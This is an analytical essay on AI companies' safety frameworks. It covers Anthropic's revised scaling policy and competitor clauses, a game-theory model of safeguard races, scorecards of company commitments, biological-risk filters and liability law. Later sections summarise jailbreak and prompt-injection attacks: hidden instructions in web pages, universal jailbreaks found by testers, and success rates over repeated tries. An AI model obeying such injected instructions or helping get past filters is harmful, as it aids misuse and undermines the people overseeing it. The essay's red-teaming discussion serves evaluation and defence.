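Anthropic changed its starting point for deciding on future safeguards, as Williams and Freund explain, but did not lower the safeguards it already had. Under the old policy, it started with strong safeguards and could weaken them if its rivals did not have similar ones. It now starts with weaker safeguards and strengthens them if its rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead.

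These two rules would lead to much the same safeguards if Anthropic always knew what its rivals were doing. But companies keep much of their security and internal testing secret, so Anthropic often won't know. When it doesn't, the old rule keeps the strong safeguards in place and the new one leaves them out.

In version 3.1, from April 2026, Anthropic added that it would "strongly consider" pausing even where its commitments about competitors did not require a pause. The current version is 3.4, from July, which Anthropic still listed as the latest on a policy page last updated on December 2, 2026.

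### What Appendix A requires

Anthropic's commitments about competitors are in Appendix A of its policy, which describes three scenarios. Their wording has not changed since February.

| Scenario | Evidence needed | What Anthropic must do | Must it delay its models? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is in the lead | It has or will imminently have a "highly capable" model, with clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon | Make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, as needed, until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
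| Competitors have strong safeguards | Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make the same strong argument | Match or exceed these competitors' overall reduction of risk, as far as it can tell | Yes, as needed, until it matches them |
| One competitor has a better safeguard | Strong evidence that the safeguard is a significant improvement on Anthropic's own and would cost Anthropic no more than a comparable amount | Make a significant effort to match or exceed it | Not necessarily |

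All three only add to what Anthropic has to do. The scenario in which a rival has a single better safeguard is the easiest to trigger, because it applies to models at any level and needs only one such rival. It resembles Hand's reasoning in *The T.J. Hooper*, and a company that applied it thoroughly would move toward the best safeguards among its peers. But Anthropic promises only to make an effort, and rivals may keep their best safeguards secret.

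The scenario about competitors with strong safeguards is much harder to trigger, because it requires evidence about every relevant competitor. If there are five, and each independently has an 80% chance of being able to prove that its safeguards are strong, the chance that all five can is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. One careless competitor, or a careful one that publishes little, is enough to release Anthropic from the commitment.

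Anthropic's commitment when it is in the lead has a time limit. If Anthropic is six months ahead and needs ten months to make its model safe, it must delay only until its lead is no longer significant. It could then go ahead without having made the argument.

Neither of the scenarios that can require a delay covers the case where Anthropic's rivals are close behind and at least one of them has weak safeguards. Anthropic wrote in July that this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for.

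If marginal risk, meaning the risk a model adds to that from other companies' models, plays a major role in Anthropic's decision to go ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the risk report. Normally, the report needs approval only from the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer. When the risk from the whole industry is high and Anthropic relies on marginal risk, it must also explain how its safeguards compare with its competitors', how the comparison affected its decision, what good it does by continuing, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. It promises to say when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if the marginal risk is small. This procedure makes it harder for Anthropic to use competitors as an excuse without saying so, but it could still go ahead.

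The two scenarios that can require a delay apply only to highly capable models, meaning those that cross Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research. A model crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. The threshold is also met if Anthropic observes or expects AI progress at twice its normal rate, plausibly because AI is doing much of the research, and the trend seems likely to accelerate further. Anthropic revised this definition in April and again in July.

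The definition began to matter in November 2026. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that Anthropic told investors on November 10 that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. The day before, it had written that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain." METR had reviewed an unredacted version of Anthropic's August risk report and calculated from its figures that progress was already 1.97 times as fast, just short of double. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic still leaned toward thinking that Anthropic had not met the threshold by mid-July.

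The condition for being in the lead has two parts. Anthropic may meet the first if it expects to have a highly capable model soon. The second requires clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one too, which would be hard to find. Anthropic said it was still evaluating the implications of meeting the threshold. Outsiders can't check the forecasts behind the decision because Anthropic has not published enough of them.

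### Two companies and one bad choice

Anthropic's main reason for the new policy is a collective-action problem, in which each company does what is best for itself and all of them end up worse off. In a simple game with this problem, two companies each choose strong or weak safeguards. The risk of a catastrophe is 2% if both choose strong safeguards, 3% if only one does and 4% if neither does. Each company loses 100 in a catastrophe, so each percentage point of risk is an expected loss of 1 for each company. If only one company has weak safeguards, it also gains 2 in business from its rival.

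| | B uses strong safeguards | B uses weak safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| A uses strong safeguards | A: −2, B: −2 | A: −5, B: −1 |
| A uses weak safeguards | A: −1, B: −5 | A: −4, B: −4 |

If B uses strong safeguards, A loses 2 with strong safeguards and only 1 with weak ones. If B uses weak safeguards, A loses 5 with strong ones and 4 with weak ones. Weak safeguards are better for A whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both therefore choose weak safeguards and lose 4 each, although each would have lost only 2 if both had chosen strong ones.

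The result depends on whether the business at stake outweighs the added danger. A company that switches to weak safeguards gains or keeps business worth 2, but its expected loss from a catastrophe rises by 1. If each company would lose 250 in a catastrophe instead of 100, the expected loss would rise by 2.5, and strong safeguards would be the better choice even for a company acting alone. People who think AI could kill everyone should treat a catastrophe as a very large loss, so company heads who think this need more than lost sales to justify weak safeguards.

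Anthropic gives another reason, arguing that a careful company pausing alone could make the world less safe, partly because it would lose its ability to do safety research. The game above leaves this out, because in it one careful company always lowers the risk from 4% to 3%. To include Anthropic's claim, we can suppose that the risk is 5% when only one company uses strong safeguards. That company would then lose 7, compared with 4 if it used weak ones like its rival.

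But this also changes what happens when both companies start with strong safeguards. A company that switched to weak ones would raise the risk from 2% to 5% and gain 2 in business, for a net loss of 3, compared with a loss of 2 if it kept its strong safeguards. If Anthropic is right about the danger of being careful alone, neither company wants to weaken its safeguards first, and each mainly needs to be confident that the other won't either.

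In the original game, both companies are tempted to cheat, so a promise to match works only if they can see each other's safeguards. Suppose both promise to use strong safeguards as long as the other does. A secretly switches to weak ones, and B has some chance of noticing in time to switch too. If B notices, A loses 4, and otherwise A loses 1. With a 20% chance of being caught, A loses 1.6 on average, less than the 2 it would lose by keeping its promise. With a 50% chance, it loses 2.5. Cheating leaves A worse off on average if the chance of detection is above one in three.

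Each company also loses an extra 0.2 on average if there is a 10% chance that B wrongly thinks A has cheated and both end up with weak safeguards.

Some safeguards are much easier to observe than others. Researchers can learn roughly how good a rival's filters are by attacking its released model with jailbreaks, but they can't test its security by trying to steal its weights, or read its internal monitoring logs. Matching rivals' safeguards should therefore work best for filters and worst for security, yet stronger security is one of the main things Anthropic moved from its commitments to its industry recommendations.

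The outcome also depends on where the companies start. If both have weak safeguards and each promises to strengthen them once the other has, both can keep their promises forever and go on losing 4 a year. To change this, one of them has to go first. That company would lose 5 in the first year, but if its rival followed a year later, both would then lose only 2 a year, and the first company would recover its extra loss of 1 within the next year. If the rival never followed, the first company would lose 1 more every year than if it had kept its weak safeguards.

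In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that rivals do follow a company that goes first. He asks recruits who joined because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after a few recruits do this. He calls this a "Race to the Top" and thinks it also works through customers and the media. This would reduce the disadvantage of going first, because a careful company would win staff and perhaps customers from its rivals. It probably works better for practices that recruits can see and admire than for expensive ones that slow down a release.

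### The argument over version 3.0

Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, defended it in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He pointed out that Anthropic could always revise its policy and had specifically warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. He conceded that people could easily have thought the policy was binding.

Karnofsky also argued, as Williams and Freund summarize, that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a high threshold, because doing so could have required very costly safeguards or even a pause. He added that no one can currently achieve the highest level of security on RAND's scale, and that sufficient regulation does not look likely.

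Some critics complained that Anthropic had made its promise look more binding than it was, while others thought the promise had been stronger than Anthropic now suggested. The text partly supports both views, because the promise was on the first page and the exception was in a footnote. Anthropic benefited from its reputation for making the promise and, according to Williams and Freund, did not correct people who took the promise as binding. Karnofsky's reply explains why Anthropic was entitled to change its policy, but it offers little to people who had relied on the earlier version in deciding to work for or trust the company.

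Williams and Freund reacted rather negatively to the new policy at first but became more positive as they studied it. They thought Anthropic had three options. It could keep the promise and pause, which it believed would leave it behind less careful developers. It could keep the promise and use the exception, which would tempt it to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. Or it could drop the promise, explain why and offer something else in return. They preferred the third option, partly because they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause.

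In return, Anthropic offered regular risk reports and a public list of safety goals. The reports also cover some models that Anthropic uses only internally, and in them the company must explain why it decided to go ahead. Williams and Freund knew of no other leading AI company that did this in a structured way. But Anthropic still sets its own goals, grades its own progress and decides what to leave out.

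They also saw a downside to losing the promise. A pause would have shown the public that Anthropic considered the danger serious, and breaking the promise would have brought public scrutiny and possibly new regulation. A report in which Anthropic admits that the risk is too high and explains why it is going ahead anyway will probably attract much less attention.

Williams and Freund also worried that other companies would use the new policy as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without publishing more in return. This is a real danger because many companies had modeled their frameworks on Anthropic's and could copy the weakening too.

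Their best criticism is that Anthropic could have promised more without waiting for anyone. For example, it could have set a minimum number of staff for its safety goals, or required the board to approve the release of models above a certain level of ability. Neither would cost much or put Anthropic at a serious disadvantage. The collective-action argument is a good reason for a company not to adopt a safeguard alone if doing so could make it lose its place in the market, but it does not explain why a company would leave out safeguards like these.

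The writer Zvi Mowshowitz objects to the whole strategy in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026). He argues that Anthropic runs two races at once, one to build extremely capable AI and one to be responsible about it, and that it draws its rivals into both. He believes even Anthropic's standards are far too low, and if so, pulling rivals up to them does little to make up for speeding everyone up. He adds that a company can set an example from second place.

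Amodei accepts part of this. He writes that being ahead speeds up the field and that a company can set an example to some extent from behind, but he thinks a leading company's example works better. He considers stopping AI development neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because its benefits are so large. He also writes that Anthropic would stop if it believed nobody could build AI safely. The main disagreement is therefore about how safe careful work can make AI. The game can't settle that because its risk figures are invented.

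### The November statement and a delay

The criticism intensified when Anthropic went public. *The MisAnthropic Statement* appeared on November 18, 2026, a day before the shares began trading. Its signers accuse Anthropic of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while racing to build it first. They also write that the company "quietly weakened its safety pledges" and lobbied for self-serving regulation, and conclude that it "is not a safe AI company".

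The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, organized the statement. *'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the organizers' charges include dropping, in February, the unilateral commitments to pause. *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) counted more than 1,000 signers within a week, including Nobel laureates and winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honor.

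The charge about the pause is fair, but the word "quietly" is unfair, because Anthropic announced the new policy publicly on the day it took effect and Karnofsky explained it at length. The statement also contains no answer to the collective-action argument. Its signers could agree that Anthropic's reputation for safety was undeserved, but they could hardly have agreed on an answer, or on what a safe company would do, because they include both people who want AI development to slow down and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to speed it up.

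The accusation is most persuasive when applied to Anthropic's marketing. If Anthropic argues that it can't be much more careful than its rivals allow, it should not also attract investors and staff by presenting itself as much more careful than they are. Anthropic can correctly answer that it still promises some things unconditionally and publishes more about its risks than most companies do, but this is a smaller difference than many of its admirers had believed there was.

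The charge about lobbying is harder to judge, because Anthropic has taken different positions on different bills. It opposed the Illinois bill that would have shielded developers from liability for catastrophes. Amodei wrote in his November essay that "simply complying with AI legislation should not protect AI companies from liability," a passage Mowshowitz quotes with approval. A company that mainly wanted legal cover would be unlikely to take that position.

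Amodei published the essay twelve days after the statement and used it to announce a delay. In *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, Nolan (2026) reports that Anthropic postponed training its next-generation model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment, and might extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January. Amodei said that no safety incident had prompted the decision. He also proposed that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to develop the next one. Anthropic will try a 14-day wait on its own.

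A month earlier, the same critic had concluded from Anthropic's filing for investors that the company would not slow down on its own (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*). The delay is some evidence against that conclusion, since Anthropic did not wait for its rivals to slow down too. It is also the kind of pause that Anthropic had said since April it might consider outside Appendix A. But no published commitment clearly required the delay, so Anthropic can end it whenever it likes.

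The gap between 14 days and 60 to 90 days fits the collective-action argument quite well, because Anthropic is doing a little alone and asking for a law that would make everyone do more. It also fits a company that wants credit for caution without giving up much. Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% when the market opened after the announcement, so investors did not seem to expect the delay to cost the company much. A delay long enough for a rival to take its customers would better test how much Anthropic is willing to lose by being careful alone.

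## Checking what companies did against what they wrote

Anthropic did more than its documents clearly required when it delayed its next model. Outsiders have more often looked for companies doing less than their documents require, and they can check this only where there is some public evidence of what a company did.

### Sixteen companies and eight promises

The most systematic check covers promises made before nearly all of the frameworks. In 2023 the White House persuaded fifteen AI companies to sign eight voluntary commitments, and Apple signed in 2024. The commitments included attacking their own models to find flaws, sharing information about dangers, protecting model weights, and reporting what their models can and can't do.

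*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no criteria and scored all sixteen companies on each. A company got a point only if its own publications, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had met the criterion. Two researchers scored every case separately and agreed on 76% of them. Awarding points at random at the same overall rate would have led to agreement on about half, so the criteria left a good deal to judgment. The whole team discussed the disagreements and settled the final scores.

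The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, and Apple came last with 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places, averaging 74% against 41% for the other ten. The Forum may have helped its members keep their promises, but they are also among the richest and most technically advanced of the sixteen companies and might have scored well without it.

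Companies did worst on protecting model weights, with an average of 17%. Eleven of the sixteen scored zero, and the best three, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, each met two of the three criteria. Only Anthropic indicated that it had a program to detect threats from its own staff. A company that scored zero may still have good security and keep it secret to avoid helping thieves. Some of the signers also develop few models of their own. But each criterion was met by at least one company, so the others could probably have disclosed more without much danger.

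All sixteen companies described what their models could do, which also helps them advertise. Half scored zero on rewarding outsiders who report flaws, and only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared private information with the government. Some high scores meant little. Fourteen companies got full marks for labeling AI-generated sound and images, but eight of them made no models that produce either.

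Signing may not have changed what any of these companies did. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies publish a report six months after making such commitments, partly to show what they are doing differently. Without such a report, a company can get credit for promising to do what it was already doing.

### Nine companies and no grade above C+

In July, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, published a broader and more recent assessment, the *AI Safety Index* (2026). Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using public evidence up to June 3 and companies' answers to a survey. The table shows the grades overall and in three of the six areas.

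| Company | Overall | Safety framework | Risk assessment | Current harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B− | C+ | B− |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C+ | C |
| Meta | D+ | C− | D+ | D− |
| Z.ai | D− | D− | F | C− |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | D− | F | C− |
| xAI | F | D | D− | F |
| DeepSeek | F | F | F | D− |
| Mistral | F | F | F | F |

The first four companies and xAI have published frameworks. Four of the five got a better grade for their framework than overall, and Google DeepMind got the same grade for both. xAI finished below Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, which have no framework. This is roughly what decoupling would look like, but very low marks for plans to control future AI also pulled down the overall grades. Making such plans may be too hard for any company to get right yet.

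The reviewers reported that no company had run trials on the models in the index to measure how much they help real people carry out dangerous tasks. They also noted OpenAI's disclosure that its model had been in broad use inside the company for a period before outside experts finished testing it. A dangerous model could therefore have caused harm internally before that testing ended.

These grades also depend heavily on what companies disclose. The Future of Life Institute says it cannot verify individual claims. It could not assess how well companies protect their model weights, the area where the signers of the White House commitments had done worst. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out that several of the reviewers are prominent critics worried about advanced AI. Mistral objected that the index penalizes companies that let anyone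 download and adapt their models.

The institute's chair, Max Tegmark, told Axios that the survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions" at companies. If so, the index gives companies a reason to outdo their peers, but mainly on things outsiders can see. Five of the nine companies answered the survey. xAI, which had answered before, did not.

### Safety reports that came late

A promise to publish something is easier to check than a promise to be careful. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without a model card describing its tests and limits. Fortune (2025) reported on April 9 that the card was still missing, which appeared to break Google's promises to the US government and international bodies. Google had said a week earlier that it had tested the model before release and that the card was "forthcoming".

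Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) appeared on April 16, about three weeks after the model. It put off the detailed technical report until after the model family's general release and described a report on dangerous capabilities as "coming soon". For those three weeks the public used the model without the information Google had promised, though Google may well have done all the necessary tests on time.

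Like Google, OpenAI and xAI published safety documentation late. Fortune notes that OpenAI published the system card for Deep Research, its research tool, weeks after releasing the tool. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 and published a model card about six weeks later.

The main consequence for Google was embarrassment. In August 2025, sixty British politicians signed an open letter accusing it of breaking its Seoul promise. By November, Google had published a separate report, the *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), on how it had applied its framework to its new flagship model. The criticism may have helped, but Google had also signed the European Code of Practice in the meantime, so it had legal reasons to improve its reporting.

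### When biological safeguards arrived

The best evidence that frameworks changed what companies did comes from the spring and summer of 2025. Until then, companies had mostly argued that their models were safe because the models could not help much with a biological weapon. Within a few months, three companies could no longer rule out that their models could give such help, and had to rely on their safeguards instead.

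Anthropic's policy at the time required a set of protections, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), for any model that reached the threshold for helping people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. In May 2025 the company activated these protections for the first time, for Claude Opus 4. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), it had not determined that the model crossed the threshold. But the model did clearly better than its predecessor on tests related to such weapons, and some outside testers said it behaved differently from any model they had seen.

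The main new safeguard was a pair of AI models that filter what users ask and what Claude answers. At first they covered only biological weapons. Anthropic trained them on invented examples of forbidden, borderline and harmless conversations. It also monitored conversations afterward, paid outsiders to report ways past the filters, and let vetted organizations apply for exemptions for legitimate research. Anthropic used more than 100 security measures to protect the model's weights. One limits how fast data can leave its systems, which would slow a thief because the weights are so large.

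Anthropic released a second model, Claude Sonnet 4, on the same day and placed it under the older, weaker standard because its test results had stayed well below the threshold. The company, its policy and its rivals were the same for both models, and the safeguards differed because the test results did. A company that wanted only to look careful could have given both models the same label or waited for a competitor to go first.

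The episode is also evidence for the other explanation, protection from blame. Eight days before the release, Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer required protection against employees who had, or could request, access to systems that process the weights. Anthropic made this change just before the standard first applied, and could then announce that it had met the standard. It could say, though, that the change made the standard more realistic.

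OpenAI followed in July, applying the safeguards its framework requires for a High biological risk when it released ChatGPT Agent, a tool that can browse the web and carry out tasks. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes this as a precaution, because the company had no definitive evidence that the tool could help a novice cause severe biological harm. Fortune (2025) reported that the safeguards included refusing suspicious requests and flagging others for experts to review.

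Google released Gemini 2.5 Deep Think on August 1. According to The Decoder, Google's tests showed that the model might have reached the alert threshold for helping people with few resources develop such weapons. Bengio and colleagues list Google among the three developers that reported stronger protections as a precaution. A few days later, OpenAI activated the same safeguards for the reasoning version of GPT-5, which far more people would use than ChatGPT Agent.

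| Date | Model | What the company added | Cost to users or the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini | An automated monitor for biological and chemical requests | Some refused requests |
| May 2025 | Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 | Filters, later monitoring, stronger security | Extra computing, some harmless questions blocked |
| July 2025 | OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent | Full safeguards for High biological risk | Refused requests, expert reviewers' time |
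| August 2025 | Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | Stronger protections as a precaution | Unclear |
| August 2025 | OpenAI's GPT-5 reasoning model | The same safeguards as ChatGPT Agent | Refusals for many more users |
| By September 2025 | xAI's Grok 4 Fast | A policy of refusing clearly harmful requests | Unclear |

Meta is missing because at the time it let anyone download its main models. A company can train such a model to refuse, but it can't filter what people do with the model on their own computers.

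As the first row shows, OpenAI put a monitor on o3 and o4-mini a month before Anthropic acted, even though it judged that neither model had reached its High threshold. So a company can add a biological safeguard that its framework doesn't require. Anthropic was the first to add one because of a threshold, and OpenAI and Google did the same within about ten weeks.

Ten weeks is too short to show who copied whom. The three companies' models were improving at about the same rate, so their tests would have begun to give worrying results at about the same time even if none had known what the others were doing. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) announced layered safeguards in June, and a company needs longer than a month to build them. Shared thinking about where to set thresholds probably mattered more than imitation in those weeks.

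### What the filters cost

Anthropic has been the most open about what its filters cost to run. An early research version (Mrinank Sharma and colleagues, 2025) needed 23.7% more computing than the unfiltered model, or about 19% of the total computing. It also refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary requests. Anthropic called the added computing for Claude Opus 4 "moderate". Amodei wrote in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* that the filters made up close to 5% of the total cost of running some of the company's models.

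If Larch, the hypothetical model, cost $2 billion a year to run and filters made up 5% of that, the filters would cost $100 million a year. A rival without filters could use that money to lower its prices. This is the competitive trap from the risk-reduction explanation, and Amodei worried that companies might remove their filters for this reason.

Filters block some harmless questions. Suppose Larch gets 10 million requests a day, of which 10 are dangerous. A filter that blocked 0.38% of the harmless ones would stop 38,000 harmless requests a day to catch at most 10 dangerous ones. Most of the people blocked would only be annoyed, but some would be biologists who needed the answer. That is a good reason to improve the filter and exempt researchers, as Anthropic did. It is also a reason to build the filter around a narrow set of dangerous subjects.

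### The model Anthropic held back

In April 2026 Anthropic went further and withheld a model, Claude Mythos Preview, from the public. The model had found thousands of previously unknown software flaws, including some in nearly every major operating system and web browser, and could write working attacks without human guidance. The Future of Life Institute notes that in some cases this cost less than $50 a run. Anthropic gave selected organizations access so they could fix their software first.

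Anthropic gave up sales of its most capable model, at least for a time, and no rival had done the same with a comparable one. By that measure, holding the model back is better evidence of restraint than the biological filters. But it is weak evidence that the framework works, because Anthropic had removed cyberattacks from its policy two months earlier and no threshold required it to hold the model back. Anthropic may also have benefited, because withholding a model as too dangerous advertises its capability to customers and investors, although an outside review by Epoch AI in June 2026 did find a real jump in the model's ability to exploit flaws.

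Later restrictions are harder to interpret because the government stepped in. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a related model with safeguards, to the public in June. Within days the US Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend it, citing national security, but later lifted the restrictions. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI then limited the preview of GPT-5.6 to trusted partners at the government's request. OpenAI's restriction may have been sensible, but it doesn't show that companies follow a careful competitor's example.

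### Are the safeguards harder to defeat?

The Sharma study also found that the early filters cut the success rate of jailbreaks in automated tests from 86% to 4.4%. Anthropic's own staff did much of this research, and people trying to get past a filter will invent attacks that automated tests don't include. Outsiders whom Anthropic paid to attack the Claude Opus 4 version of the filters found a small number of jailbreaks that might have worked, which the company says it fixed.

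The British government's AI Security Institute has tested such safeguards from outside. Its experts look for universal jailbreaks, single strategies that reliably get past a model's protections on many questions. In December 2025 the institute reported that they had needed about 10 minutes to find one for biological misuse in one model, and more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, in another released six months later. But they eventually found a universal jailbreak in every system they tested, and a comparison of two models doesn't show that the whole industry improved as much.

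A safeguard that takes seven hours of expert work to break would probably stop a curious amateur, but perhaps not a patient group with the right skills. It may still be useful, because the thresholds concern people with only basic training. It would be much less useful if someone who found a jailbreak posted it online, so Anthropic also watches public forums and black markets for jailbreaks and aims to block new ones within days or weeks.

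The success rate of another kind of attack, prompt injection, depends heavily on the number of tries. The attacker hides instructions in something the model reads, such as a web page. Bengio and colleagues report that success rates have fallen slightly over time but that attackers with ten tries still succeed about half the time. If each try were independent, a single one would work only 6.7% of the time. A company could then truthfully advertise that its model resists 93% of attempts, even though an attacker who made forty attempts would succeed 94% of the time.

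Companies try to solve this by using several safeguards at once. If a filter, a model's own training and later monitoring each independently missed 10% of dangerous requests, only 1 in 1,000 would get past all three. If all three missed the same requests, 1 in 10 would get through. A shared industry practice has a similar weakness, since a jailbreak that works on one company's filter may also work on its competitors' if they all built their filters the same way.

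### What happened to the company at the bottom

Among the companies with the most capable models, xAI is the furthest below its peers. SaferAI scores it especially low on the risk-reduction commitments in its framework. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute found no procedure connecting xAI's thresholds to its model release decisions, which left the thresholds "effectively non-binding".

The company's own results look much better. According to xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025), the model answered none of the harmful requests in one set of tests, even when users tried jailbreaks. In another set, it complied with 8% of requests to carry out harmful tasks. These figures are for a text model on tests that xAI chose, so even if they are accurate, they may be a poor guide to what people can do with the company's other products.

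In January 2026, people used Grok's image tools to undress real people in photographs, including minors, and posted the results on X, which xAI owns. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok for a time. Regulators in Britain and the European Union opened investigations into X, and California's attorney general sent xAI a letter demanding that it stop. People shown in the images also sued. Within about two weeks of the scandal becoming international news, X announced it would stop Grok from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothes.

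Governments were therefore willing to act against xAI, and the company responded quickly. But they acted over visible harm, using laws on illegal images, privacy and online safety. No regulator or court appears to have penalized xAI for its weak framework or for doing less than its rivals about biological weapons. A company that falls behind on a risk that has not yet caused harm can expect little more than bad grades, at least until someone enforces the new state laws. This suggests that the legal pressure to match competitors is weaker in practice than assumed in the liability figures earlier in this account.

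### Judging two practices by the five signs

The five observable differences in conduct give different results for publishing a framework and for running biological safeguards.

| What to look for | Publishing a framework | Running biological safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Costs that peers do not bear | Little sign | Yes, though briefly among the leaders |
| Change with evidence, not only with peers | Mixed | Mostly yes |
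| Outside checks | Of the text, rarely of compliance | Of filters, rarely of security |
| Consequences for breaking it | Almost none before 2026 | Untested |
| Less harm or measured risk | No direct evidence | Harder to defeat; effect on harm unknown |

A small team can write a framework in a few months, and twelve companies have published one. Anthropic took some risk by going first in 2023, since nobody knew how costly its promises would become. Later companies could see what others had promised before choosing their own words. Running filters, by contrast, costs money every day. The period when only Anthropic was paying for its full set of safeguards lasted just from May to July 2025, but Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all still pay more than a developer that has no such safeguards. The main gap in this evidence is how much OpenAI and Google spend.

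On the second sign, companies have both strengthened and weakened their frameworks. Google added lower thresholds as models improved, which looks like a response to evidence. But Google and xAI removed specific commitments without explaining why, and all four of the leading American developers in the index weakened their promises to pause. The biological safeguards have a better record, because Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 different protections on the same day. A company keeping its filters after a major rival dropped them would be stronger evidence, but no such case is known.

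Anyone can read a company's framework or notice a missing model card, but it is much harder to find out whether the company ran its tests properly. This may change soon. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a White House body called the SI Force has given leading developers until December 31, 2026, to hire outside safety auditors. Outsiders can test a released model's biological filters themselves by attacking the model and publishing how long it took, but they can't test the security of its weights this way.

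The late model cards in 2025 led to bad press and a letter from politicians, but no penalty. Since January 2026 California has been able to fine large developers for breaking their published frameworks, so this mark could improve if it ever does. There is hardly any evidence about the safeguards. Anthropic reserved the right to remove its ASL-3 protections if it decided that Claude Opus 4 didn't need them, and its current policy promises biological protections at least as strong as the existing ones. Outside testers might catch a company that secretly weakened its filters, but no company has been caught doing this, so nobody knows what the consequences would be.

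A framework can reduce harm only by changing what a company does. The clearest example is the activation of ASL-3, where the framework called for filters. But companies also act without a threshold, as OpenAI's monitor in April 2025 and the restriction of Mythos Preview show, so the framework deserves only part of the credit for the filters. The filters have made misuse slower and harder in tests, but it is not known whether they have stopped anyone who would otherwise have built a weapon.

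On this evidence, publishing a framework looks more like protection from blame, and running the biological safeguards looks more like risk reduction. A company that only publishes a framework shields itself from criticism at little expense. If it also sets a threshold, tests honestly and pays to run a filter, the framework benefits the public too.

### What a comparison group would add

None of this proves that the safeguards prevented an attack, and major biological attacks are too rare for a quiet year or two to show it. A comparison group is hard to find, because the leading AI developers adopted their safeguards at nearly the same time, and the developers that did not adopt them differ in other ways. DeepSeek, for instance, lets people download its models, works under Chinese law and has fewer advanced chips. If its models were easier to misuse than Claude, the lack of a framework would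 be one of several possible reasons.

The same problem affects any claim that signing the Seoul commitments made companies safer, because the companies most willing to sign may already have been the most careful. Even the comparison between Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 shows only that Anthropic followed its threshold. It doesn't show what the company would have done without one.

Smaller comparisons could show how well a particular safeguard works. Testers could attack the same model with and without its filter, as Sharma and colleagues did, or measure how much each version helps volunteers with harmless tasks that need similar skills to dangerous ones. A company could introduce a new filter for a randomly chosen half of its users and count how many harmless questions it blocks and how many jailbreaks get past it. These comparisons would not show whether the company would have built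 the safeguard without a framework, or whether a determined attacker would have used another company's model instead.

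## Choosing rules under which a shared standard lowers risk

AI companies will probably keep copying each other whatever the law is, because copying takes little effort and nobody is sure what works. But lawmakers, courts and insurers can change what a company gains by copying.

### Making a company pay even if it was careful

Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes even if it was careful, so following industry practice is no defense. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil compares AI development to blasting with dynamite and keeping a pet tiger. A tiger's owner must pay if the tiger bites someone, even if every other owner uses the same cage.

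Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, compares strict liability with negligence. Suppose a company spends *x* on care, and an accident that does harm *h* has probability *p*(*x*), which falls as *x* rises. The best level of care for society minimizes *x* + *p*(*x*)*h*. Under strict liability the company pays both parts of that sum, so its own interest leads it to choose that level. Under negligence it owes nothing once it takes as much care as the court requires, so it spends exactly that much. If the court has calculated the best level correctly, both rules lead to the same care.

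Negligence is much harder for a court to apply than strict liability, which requires it to establish only what harm the company caused. Under negligence, the court must also work out how much care would have been best and how much the company took. A court that can't do this may fall back on custom, and companies will then spend as much on care as their rivals do. Courts also can't see some kinds of care, such as how hard testers tried to draw out a model's abilities, so a company worried only about negligence has little reason to pay for them.

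A negligence rule can also encourage too much of a dangerous activity. *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Shavell 1980) was the first paper to analyze this problem. Suppose the maker of Larch, the hypothetical model, has taken every reasonable precaution, which leaves a yearly 1 in 10,000 chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe. That is $100 million a year in expected harm. If Larch earns a profit of $60 million a year, the company will release it under a negligence rule, because it owes nothing for the remaining risk. Under strict liability, a company able to pay the full damages would expect to lose $40 million a year and would keep Larch off the market. That could be a mistake if Larch also brought its users large benefits that the company couldn't charge for, because the company would be liable for all the harm but earn only part of the value it created.

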